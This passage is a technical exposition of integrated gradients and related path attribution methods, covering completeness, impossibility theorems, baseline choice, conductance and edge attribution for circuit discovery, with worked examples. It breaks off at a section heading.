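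This simpler test catches the missing OR component. If the circuit contains only $z_1$, removing it leaves $z_2$ in place and the output stays at 1. But for AND, a circuit containing only $z_1$ passes, because removing $z_1$ brings the output down to 0. Chen and colleagues confirm that the smallest circuit with the best possible score on the removal test contains all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, while the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one from each OR gate. A circuit therefore needs to do well on both tests.

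### Two impossibility theorems

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that completeness is incompatible with another natural property, weak dependence on the input. The theorem concerns piecewise-linear functions, such as networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. These functions divide the input space into regions, and in region $i$ the output is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of slopes and $b_i$ is a constant. An attribution method has weak dependence on the input if its attributions are constant within each region, as plain gradients are.

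Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one, requiring only that a fixed formula can recover the output, or its difference from the baseline's output, from the attributions and the inputs. Adding up the attributions is one such formula, so integrated gradients qualify. The theorem states that no method with one attribution per input can have both properties in general, because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the slopes and the constant, and the method has only $D$ numbers to describe them.

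Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ if both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients give:

| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs are in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore find the attributions at the first two inputs counter-intuitive.

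They are less strange as answers to a question about the baseline. The function in the example jumps to 0 outside the two regions, which a ReLU network cannot do, but a version without jumps has the same attributions at all three inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big[x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\big] + \big[3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big].$$

In this version the two inputs do not interact, and the attributions equal the effects patching would measure. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, returning $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 2.5, and returning $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 3.5. The slopes instead describe the effect of a small further change.

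It is possible to have both properties by giving attributions to more than the inputs. For a ReLU network with biases $b$ (the constants added at its units), Srinivas and Fleuret show that

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b,$$

where each bias contributes its value times the slope of the output with respect to it. As attributions they use the slopes $\nabla_x f$, without multiplying them by $x$, together with the contribution of each bias. These numbers stay the same throughout a region, which gives weak dependence, and the formula recovers the output from them and the input, which gives completeness in the looser sense. The drawback is that much of the credit can go to constants. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the whole output of 1 goes to the constant in front and none to $x$, even though raising $x$ from 0 is what raised the output.

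*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that inferences about a model from its attributions can be no better than random guesses. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. It assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

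A single variable is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output will rise if $x$ rises slightly, and the baseline is 0 and the input 1. Compare

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = 3x - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{2}{3}).$$

Both functions go from 0 to 1, so every complete method attributes 1 to $x$ in both cases. But at the input, $A$ has a slope of 1 and $B$ has a slope of −3, so the attribution doesn't show which way the output will move when $x$ changes slightly. The same problem occurs with several variables when the function is a sum of one-variable terms, because integrated gradients attribute to each variable the change in its own term between baseline and input, whatever the slope at the input. A rich class of models includes some with the same changes in each term but different behavior near the input.

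This theorem shows what can go wrong within a class of models. It does not show that attributions are uninformative for every trained network or every question. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than the theorem.

Several approaches remain possible under the theorem. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the attributions reveal it. For questions about very small changes, one can use the plain gradient. For a well-defined question, one can run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. Activation patching takes this last approach inside the network, so it can distinguish AND from OR when integrated gradients cannot.

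### Do attributions need to add up?

Some researchers doubt that completeness is worth having. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post from an AI safety organisation, defends integrated gradients as a way to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next. It lists completeness among the standard requirements for an attribution method. One commenter saw no need for completeness and doubted that any sensible method could provide it. They also saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline, which integrated gradients include in their average. Another commenter replied that completeness is a form of normalisation, and that scores without any bound hardly seem to be attributions. Both said they were not very confident.

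Normalisation has practical uses. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* attributes predicted risk to features computed from patients' signals. It sums the attributions for each signal instead of averaging them, to keep them on roughly the same scale as the model's output. Shares must also add up to the whole if we want to say that one attention head accounts for a third of a change.

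But completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. In the example at the start of this section, the attributions were 6 and −5 for a total change of 1, and a larger coefficient would make both larger in magnitude. Normalisation also matters little for finding circuits. Researchers usually rank the edges and keep those at the top, and multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change which edges they keep. The commenter therefore has the better argument for this use, which depends on the ranking picking out the right edges.

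Another argument for integrated gradients, that they can take less compute than patching, does not depend on completeness. As noted in the discussion under the post, patching every pair of features in two layers of $d$ features takes on the order of $d^2$ runs. Integrated gradients need a number of backward passes proportional to $d$ times the number of steps along the path.

Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines attributions from many inputs. If one feature raises another by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its mean attribution is 0, even though it affects the other feature on every input. Apollo Research therefore uses the root mean square, which is 1 here. The combined scores no longer add up to the total, but Apollo Research found them workable in practice.

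## How the path and the baseline change the answer

The choice of baseline and of the path from it to the input affects how a gradient method divides the total among the inputs. Integrated gradients uses a straight path. Other paths give the same total but can divide it differently.

### Path methods

A path is a curve $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$. The path method for that curve attributes to $x_i$ the amount

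$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt,$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which $x_i$ moves. On the straight line each variable moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula reduces to integrated gradients. Completeness holds for every path, by the same chain-rule argument as before.

For a product, as in the previous section, the shares depend on which variable switches first. Switching the variables in turn is one kind of path, and other paths give other shares. For $f = x_1 x_2$, the slope for each variable is the value of the other, and the attributions between a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$ are:

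| Path | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line $(t, t)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve $(t, t^2)$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

On the curve $(t, t^k)$, $x_1$ gets $1/(k+1)$, so a suitable $k$ produces any split one likes.

### Path dependence measures interaction

With two variables, one can calculate exactly how far two paths disagree. Suppose that neither variable ever turns back on either path, and that one path runs above the other, meaning that it has the larger $x_2$ at each value of $x_1$. At a given $x_1$, the slope for $x_1$ differs between the paths only because $x_2$ differs:

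$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\Big|_{\text{upper}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\Big|_{\text{lower}} = \int_{\text{lower}}^{\text{upper}} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\, dx_2.$$

Adding up these differences as $x_1$ moves from its baseline to its actual value gives

$$A_1^{\text{upper}} - A_1^{\text{lower}} = \iint_D \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\, dx_1\, dx_2,$$

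where $D$ is the region between the two paths. This is a case of Green's theorem, which turns an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the area inside it. By completeness, $x_2$ loses exactly what $x_1$ gains.

For the product, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference in attribution equals the area between the two paths. The straight line and the path that moves $x_1$ first enclose a triangle of area 1/2, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 more attribution on the straight line. The two paths that move one variable at a time enclose the whole square, so their attributions to $x_1$ differ by 1.

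Path dependence therefore measures interaction between variables. An additive function, such as $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, has a mixed derivative of 0 everywhere, so every path gives the same attributions. With more variables, the attribution to $x_i$ is the same on every path if $x_i$ does not interact with any of the others.

The integral over the whole rectangle between baseline and input equals the interaction $I$ defined in the previous section, which is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. But $I$ depends only on the function's values at the four corners, so it can be 0 even when different paths give different attributions. This happens with the contrived function in that section, $z_1 + 30\,z_1(1 - z_1)(z_1 - z_2)$. Its mixed derivative is $30(2z_1 - 1)$, which is negative in the left half of the square and positive in the right half. The halves cancel, so moving one variable at a time gives $(1, 0)$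 in either order. The triangle below the diagonal contains more of the right half than of the left, so the integral over it is 5, and the straight line gives $(6, -5)$.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivatives are zero inside each piece. Inputs interact only at the boundaries between pieces, where the gradient jumps. Two paths with the same endpoints can therefore give different attributions only if the region between them contains such a boundary.

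### What the axioms single out

Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that a rule for dividing a project's cost among its users satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods whose paths are monotone, meaning that no variable reverses direction along the path. The weights may depend on the input, but not on the function $f$. This statement of the theorem follows *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022).

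Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks and concluded that path methods are the only ones that satisfy their axioms. They also wanted symmetric variables, whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output, to get equal attributions when the variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. According to the 2017 paper, the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this.

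The word "single" matters because averages of paths can also be symmetric. For example, the Shapley value averages over all orders of switching the variables, and it can differ sharply from integrated gradients. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line $(t, 3t)$, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so the output has a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, and integrated gradients give $(1, 0)$. If the variables switch one at a time, the output rises only at the second switch. Each variable comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

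Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective. One could argue that $x_1$ was the bottleneck and deserves the credit, or that both variables had to rise. Their case against the Shapley value is mainly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, so switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs, far more than integrated gradients need. The partly switched images also look unlike anything in the training data.

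In the same example, the straight-line path has a weakness: a small change in the input can shift all of the attribution from one variable to the other. Integrated gradients attribute everything to $x_1$ for an input of $(1, 1.01)$ and everything to $x_2$ for $(1.01, 1)$, while the Shapley value stays at 1/2 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that attributions can change this abruptly in a network with ReLU or max functions. They also bound how fast the attributions can change when the gradient changes smoothly.

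#### What was wrong with the claims

Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for networks, so Lundstrom and colleagues looked for methods that satisfy the axioms without being averages of monotone paths. Paths that turn back provide such methods. For $x_1 x_2$, one such path goes once around the unit square by raising $x_1$, raising $x_2$, lowering $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$, and then raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ in turn. The resulting attributions, $(-1, 2)$, satisfy completeness, but $x_1$ gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the output, which cannot happen with an average of monotone paths.

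Such paths can also break sensitivity, the requirement that a variable gets credit if it alone has changed. Take the function $x_1 x_2$, and let $x_1$ go from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ is 1 at both ends. A path that lowers $x_2$ to 0, raises $x_1$ to 1 and then restores $x_2$ gives $x_2$ all the credit for the change in output. Completeness therefore implies sensitivity for monotone paths, but not in general. This matters inside a network because a hidden activation may rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line.

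Friedman's conclusion holds for smooth functions if we add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. This axiom requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLUs, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks. They leave open whether every method that satisfies only the original axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

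The symmetry claim fails for a different reason. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the axiom constrains a path only when the two variables have equal values. A method may follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

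For $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1/2)$, this path gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. The axiom permits the unequal split because the two inputs differ in value.

To exclude these paths, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires the attributions to stay the same when a variable's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If the baseline and input differ in every variable, we can then rescale the variables so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Because the variables are now equal to one another at both endpoints, symmetry requires them to move together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from the original baseline to the original input.

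This still assumes a single path. The Shapley value is also symmetric and unaffected by units, so ruling it out requires stronger axioms. One such axiom, proportionality, requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients satisfy this by giving 16 and 48, but the Shapley value gives 19 and 45.

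Another is symmetric monotonicity, which compares attributions per unit of movement. If the slope of one function in $x_i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of another in $x_j$, then $x_i$ may not get more per unit than $x_j$. Take $x_1^3/3$ and $x_1^2 x_2$, with all variables going from 0 to 1. The slope of the first in $x_1$ and the slope of the second in $x_2$ are both $x_1^2$, so the two attributions must be equal. Integrated gradients give 1/3 for both, while the Shapley value gives 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

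| Axioms | Methods that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Weighted averages of monotone path methods |
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance, for a single monotone path | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (in a slightly stronger form for ReLU networks) | Integrated gradients |

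So integrated gradients are unique only if we accept the extra axioms. Proportionality makes sense when the inputs are sums of money paid into one fund, but it is harder to defend for pixels, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more natural in cost sharing. They also prove how the straight-line path divides credit among the variables in a product. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, integrated gradients give $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because it supplies 100 of the 101 factors, while the Shapley value gives each variable half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients split more equitable, but they doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

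### The argument from rotation

Apollo Research arrives at the straight-line path by a different argument. A hidden layer's activation is a vector, which researchers can describe with any set of perpendicular axes. If they rotate the axes until one points along the activation vector, and the baseline is zero, only the coordinate on that axis differs from the baseline. Apollo Research requires that coordinate to get all of the attribution and the others to get none.

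The straight line meets this requirement, because the other coordinates stay at zero all the way. To see how a bent path fails, return to the move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ and use the rotated coordinates

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Here $u$ runs along the diagonal and $v$ across it. Let the output be $x_2^2$, which equals $(u + v)^2/2$. On the path that moves $x_1$ first, $v$ goes from 0 to about −0.71 and back. It receives an attribution of 1/2, although it is 0 at both ends.

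Apollo Research's proof sketch also has to rule out averages of bent paths. It relies on the claim that monotone paths never produce negative attributions, so nothing can cancel. This step fails because $v$ gets an attribution of −1/2 if $x_2$ moves first, and averaging the two orders gives it 0.

The conclusion can still be proved with a better choice of function, $f = -uv^2/2$. Integration by parts gives $v$ an attribution of $\tfrac{1}{2}\int v^2\, du$. On any path that is monotone in the original coordinates, $u$ only increases, so this integral is positive unless the path is straight. Averaging positive attributions cannot give 0, so every method that uses a bent path fails on this function.

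The argument favors the straight line only if we also assume that the path stays the same curve when the axes rotate. A rule such as "move one coordinate at a time" chooses a new curve for each set of axes. In the rotated axes only one coordinate has to move, so the rule gives that coordinate all of the attribution and passes Apollo Research's test as stated.

This demand is reasonable for the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. The case for it is weaker for MLP neurons, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and even weaker for pixels. Rotation also changes what counts as an interaction. The product $x_1 x_2$ equals $(u^2 - v^2)/2$, which is additive in $u$ and $v$, so in these coordinates the attribution is 1 for $u$ and 0 for $v$ along every path.

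### What the baseline assumes

The path matters only if variables interact, but the baseline matters even for additive functions. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives attributions of 3 and 1, while a baseline of $(1, 0)$ gives 0 and 1. The attributions divide the difference between the function's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes which difference they explain.

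Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image, or an all-zero embedding for text. The attributions then sum to roughly the output itself. A zero baseline assumes that zero means "absent", which is often false. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0 it would get no attribution, because it equals the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale.

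Any fixed baseline has such a blind spot. A mean baseline, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common choices, treats the average value as carrying no information, so it gives no attribution to any variable that is at its average. In hidden layers, it also prevents attributions from adding up consistently from layer to layer, because a layer's average activation usually differs from what the network computes when it receives the previous layer's average. Apollo Research found no principled way to choose between zero and the mean.

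If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, fine detail counts as information and broad patches of colour count as background, so pixels that differ from their neighbours get more attribution. A baseline of random noise doesn't have this bias, but some pixels will match the noise by chance and get almost no attribution.

Averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. In expected gradients, the baselines are usually other examples from the training data, so a pixel can get credit if it differs from any of them. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, which is the form of completeness that Lundstrom and colleagues adopt for such methods. They therefore explain why the network treats this image differently from a typical one. This method takes more computation because the sum covers many baselines as well as many points on each line.

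Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They replaced the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, particularly when the replacement pixels were blurred. This kind of test also requires a definition of "missing", and it may favour the baseline that uses the same definition. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which baseline was best.

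Most of these objections do not apply in circuit finding, where the baseline is normally the corrupted prompt, a real input chosen to match the clean one. For attributions in general, Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the baseline and path. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

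### Alternatives to the straight line

Even when both endpoints are realistic, the points between them may not be. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between two word embeddings usually matches no word. The network was not trained on such points, so its gradients there may be arbitrary. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) observes that a point on the straight line can have close neighbours with very high and very low scores. The large gradients between these neighbours enter the attributions, even though the path passes through neither.

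#### Paths that follow the gradient

Guided integrated gradients choose the path while the calculation runs:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the slope for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the tenth with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs.
3. Move only those pixels towards the input, and record slope times distance for each.
4. Repeat until all the pixels have arrived.

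At each step, the method moves the pixels that currently matter least, in a greedy attempt to keep the total size of all the contributions small. It credits each pixel with what that pixel's movement adds to the output. Kapishnikov and colleagues report less noise outside the object and better results than related methods in nearly every experiment. The path can stray far from the straight line, so they also offer a version that returns to the line at fixed points. Because each step depends on the last, the steps for one image cannot run in parallel.

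Completeness, dummy and symmetry still hold, but linearity does not, because the path depends on the function. For the product $x_1 x_2$, both slopes are equal at the starting point $(0, 0)$, so the variables move together to $(1, 1)$ and each gets 1/2. If the function is instead $x_1 x_2 + 0.01x_1$, the slope at the start is 0.01 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Because its slope is smaller, $x_2$ moves all the way first and gets no credit. The attributions are $(1.01, 0)$, whereas linearity requires $(0.51, 0.5)$, so a term that contributes about 1 per cent of the output has shifted about half of the credit. Without linearity, one can no longer compute the attributions for a logit difference by subtracting those for the two logits.

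#### Paths that stay near the data

Another approach keeps the intermediate points realistic. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, MIG and EIG, whose paths run through the latent space of a generative model, the space of codes from which it produces images. Each intermediate image is therefore plausible under that model. However, the generative model must be trained separately, and its errors can affect the result. Pixel values can also both rise and fall along the path, so the guarantees of sensitivity and non-decreasing positivity that come with monotone paths no longer apply.

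Kim and colleagues propose a path that needs no generative model. They treat the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns. The path adds these patterns from largest to smallest, with some overlap. In photographs, the large patterns tend to be broad shapes and the small ones texture and noise, so the outline usually appears before the details. Without the overlap, the sum at each stage would be the closest possible approximation to the full difference using that number of patterns. They stress that this does not prove the attributions are faithful, and that the link between pattern size and coarseness is only an empirical regularity.

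The method keeps completeness, dummy and linearity. Kim and colleagues also prove that if rotating or reflecting the whole image never changes the output, the attributions rotate or reflect with the image. This is weaker than symmetry between any two pixels. For example, suppose the baseline is black and a four-pixel image has the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The two pixels in the top row both go from 0 to 1, but the path moves them at different rates. If the output is their product, the method attributes about 0.28 to the left pixel and 0.72 to the right one. The fourth pixel is 0 in both the baseline and the image, but it rises to about 0.41 along the path before returning to 0, so it may also receive attribution.

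#### Averages over baselines

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, a paper from April 2026, averages over baselines without leaving the straight line. It places the baseline at a random point on the line between the original baseline and the input, computes integrated gradients from there, and takes the expected value. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only if the random baseline lies before it. If all positions are equally likely, this has probability $\alpha$, and the average reduces to a single integral:

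$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

This takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. It measures how the output differs from its average along the path, so the attributions are not complete in the usual sense. For $x_1 x_2$, each variable gets 1/3, and these sum to 2/3, which is the output (1) minus the average output (1/3). A pixel that equals the original baseline still gets 0, even if it matters to the output.

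The main advantage claimed for the method is stability. If each gradient contains independent random noise, the variance of the attributions falls to a third of its former value, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* confirms this on three functions of three variables with artificial noise. But the weight also shrinks the signal. For a linear function, it halves every attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 per cent, so the noise becomes larger relative to the attribution. The method can reduce relative noise only if the informative gradients lie towards the input end of the path. In the image classifiers that Miglani and colleagues tested, most of the rise in output came early in the path, nearer the baseline.

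#### Credit for causes

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still takes gradients at points on the straight line, but it can move credit from an input to the inputs that cause it. This requires a graph of which inputs cause which others and a model that predicts each input from its causes. Suppose the output is $x_2$, both inputs go from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ causes $x_2$, with a predicted value of $0.8x_1$. The method attributes 0.8 to $x_1$ and the unexplained 0.2 to $x_2$.

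This violates the dummy axiom, because the network does not use $x_1$. A biologist who wants to find the gene that drives the others may still prefer this attribution, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports recovering such genes in simulated data more accurately than the methods it was compared with. But if the goal is to find which inputs the network uses, $x_1$ should get 0.

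## From inputs to hidden units and edges

So far we have attributed the change in a network's output to its inputs. To score an attention head or a connection, we have to attribute that change to quantities inside the network. We can't choose how those quantities move, because when the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the hidden activations follow whatever curve the network computes.

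A small example is enough to compare the possible methods. A network takes one number $x$, computes two hidden units from it and multiplies them to get the metric $L$:

$$z_1 = x, \qquad z_2 = x^2, \qquad L = z_1 z_2.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden units $z_1$ and $z_2$ and the metric also go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change in the metric to $x$, the only input. The problem is how to divide that change between $z_1$ and $z_2$.

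### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, solve this problem with the chain rule. Take a hidden layer through which all of the input's influence on the output must pass. The slope of the output with respect to an input is then a sum over the units $z_j$ of that layer:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

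Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients splits the attribution to $x_i$ into one term for each hidden unit, the part that flows through that unit. Lundstrom and colleagues use a split of this kind to find the neurons responsible for a chosen region of an image's attribution map. Adding up the terms for $z_j$ over all inputs gives its conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

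Since this only regroups the terms of a complete attribution, the conductances in the layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

In the example, the slope of $L$ with respect to $z_1$ is $z_2 = x^2$, and $z_1$ changes at rate 1, so its conductance is $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = 1/3$. For $z_2$, the slope is $z_1 = x$ and the rate is $2x$, so its conductance is $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = 2/3$.

A unit has zero conductance if changing it never affects the output, or if changing the inputs never affects the unit. If the output is a weighted sum of the units, each unit's conductance is its weight times the change in its activation.

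Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with three simpler scores, each of which fails on a small example:

- The activation itself is never negative for a ReLU unit, so it cannot show that the unit lowers the output.
- Gradient times activation can be far too large. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$ at $z = 1.01$, it gives 1.01, although the output has only reached 0.01. (The paper puts $z$ just below 1, where the slope is actually 0, but the objection holds just above it.)
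- Internal influence averages the gradient along the path without multiplying by the unit's movement. If a unit falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals the unit, the score is +1, although the unit has lowered the output.

### A path through activation space

The original implementation of conductance was slow, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images because of it. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the obstacle by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral. There it becomes

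$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dz_j}{d\alpha},$$

the rate at which the unit moves as the input travels along its line. Conductance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

This is the path method formula applied to the hidden layer instead of the input. The path is the curve that the layer's activations trace. In the example, this curve is $(t, t^2)$, which gave the same split of 1/3 and 2/3 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were inputs.

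The integral is easy to approximate from the activations and gradients at evenly spaced points on the input line. For each unit, the approximation is the sum over these points of the gradient times the unit's change since the previous point. The same runs of the network provide these values for every unit in every layer.

Because the network determines the curve, conductance depends on the layers before the unit as well as those after it. If $z_2$ were $x$ instead of $x^2$, both units would start and end at the same values as before, and the last layer would still multiply them, but each conductance would be 1/2. Someone who wants to know only how the last layer uses its two inputs may consider this dependence a defect.

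The curve can also turn back. Let $z_2 = 4x(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and keep $z_1 = x$ and $L = z_1 z_2$. The metric is 0 at both ends, and patching either unit has no effect in either direction. The conductances are 2/3 for $z_1$ and −2/3 for $z_2$, which sum to 0 as completeness requires. But $z_2$ gets a negative attribution even though it ends where it began and raising it never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues describe this weakness of non-monotone paths. Choosing a monotone path for the input doesn't guarantee that every hidden unit follows one.

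### Edges and cuts

The same integral works for a connection. The edge from node $u$ to node $v$ carries the sender's output $z_u$ into the sum that the receiver takes in. Call that sum $s_v$. The attribution to the edge is

$$C_{u \to v} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v} \cdot \frac{dz_u}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

the gradient at the receiver's input times the rate of change of the sender's output. Both are vectors, and the dot product adds up their components. The gradient covers only effects that pass through $v$, so one sender can have very different attributions on its different edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, score edges in this way.

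These edge attributions also add up to the total change, provided that we add the right ones. Divide the nodes into an earlier group, which contains the embeddings, and a later group, which contains the logits, so that no edge runs from the later group back to the earlier one. The edges that cross from the earlier group to the later one form a cut. The later nodes get everything they need through these edges, so the metric is a function of the values the edges carry. The chain rule gives

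$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_{u \to v \text{ in the cut}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_v} \cdot \frac{dz_u}{d\alpha},$$

and integrating both sides shows that the attributions across the cut sum to the total change in $L$.

In the worked example there are four edges:

| Edge | Attribution |
|---|---|
| $x \to z_1$ | 1/3 |
| $x \to z_2$ | 2/3 |
| $z_1 \to L$ | 1/3 |
| $z_2 \to L$ | 2/3 |

The two edges leaving $x$ form a cut, and so do the two edges entering $L$. A third cut, with $x$ and $z_1$ in the earlier group, consists of $x \to z_2$ and $z_1 \to L$, whose attributions again sum to 1. But the attributions of all four edges sum to 2, because each route from $x$ to $L$ has two edges and each edge is credited with the route's full contribution.

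In a transformer, the routes from the embeddings to the logits differ in length. In GPT-2 small, the shortest is a single direct edge, while the longest pass through a head and an MLP in each of the 12 layers and have 25 edges each. A sum over all edges counts the effect of a long route many more times than that of a short one, so a circuit whose edges hold 80 per cent of the summed scores does not necessarily account for 80 per cent of the behaviour. The 157 edges into the logits do form a cut, as do the 445 edges out of the embeddings, so a sum over either set counts each route once.

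Sarpong and Commey write that the conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to the change in the output. This is true if all influence passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries some influence past the neurons, so a complete sum has to include the edges that bypass them. For instance, if $z = x^2$, $L = x + z$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then $z$ has a conductance of 1 but $L$ changes by 2.

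### Four versions of the same calculation

There are several other ways to apply integrated gradients to hidden units. In an appendix to their paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare them and call conductance arguably the most principled, though recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution do not use it. On the worked example, the versions give these attributions:

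| Version | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line in activation space | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average gradient along the input path, times the unit's total change | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| One unit moved alone, the other held at its final value | 1 | 1 | 2 |

#### A straight line in activation space

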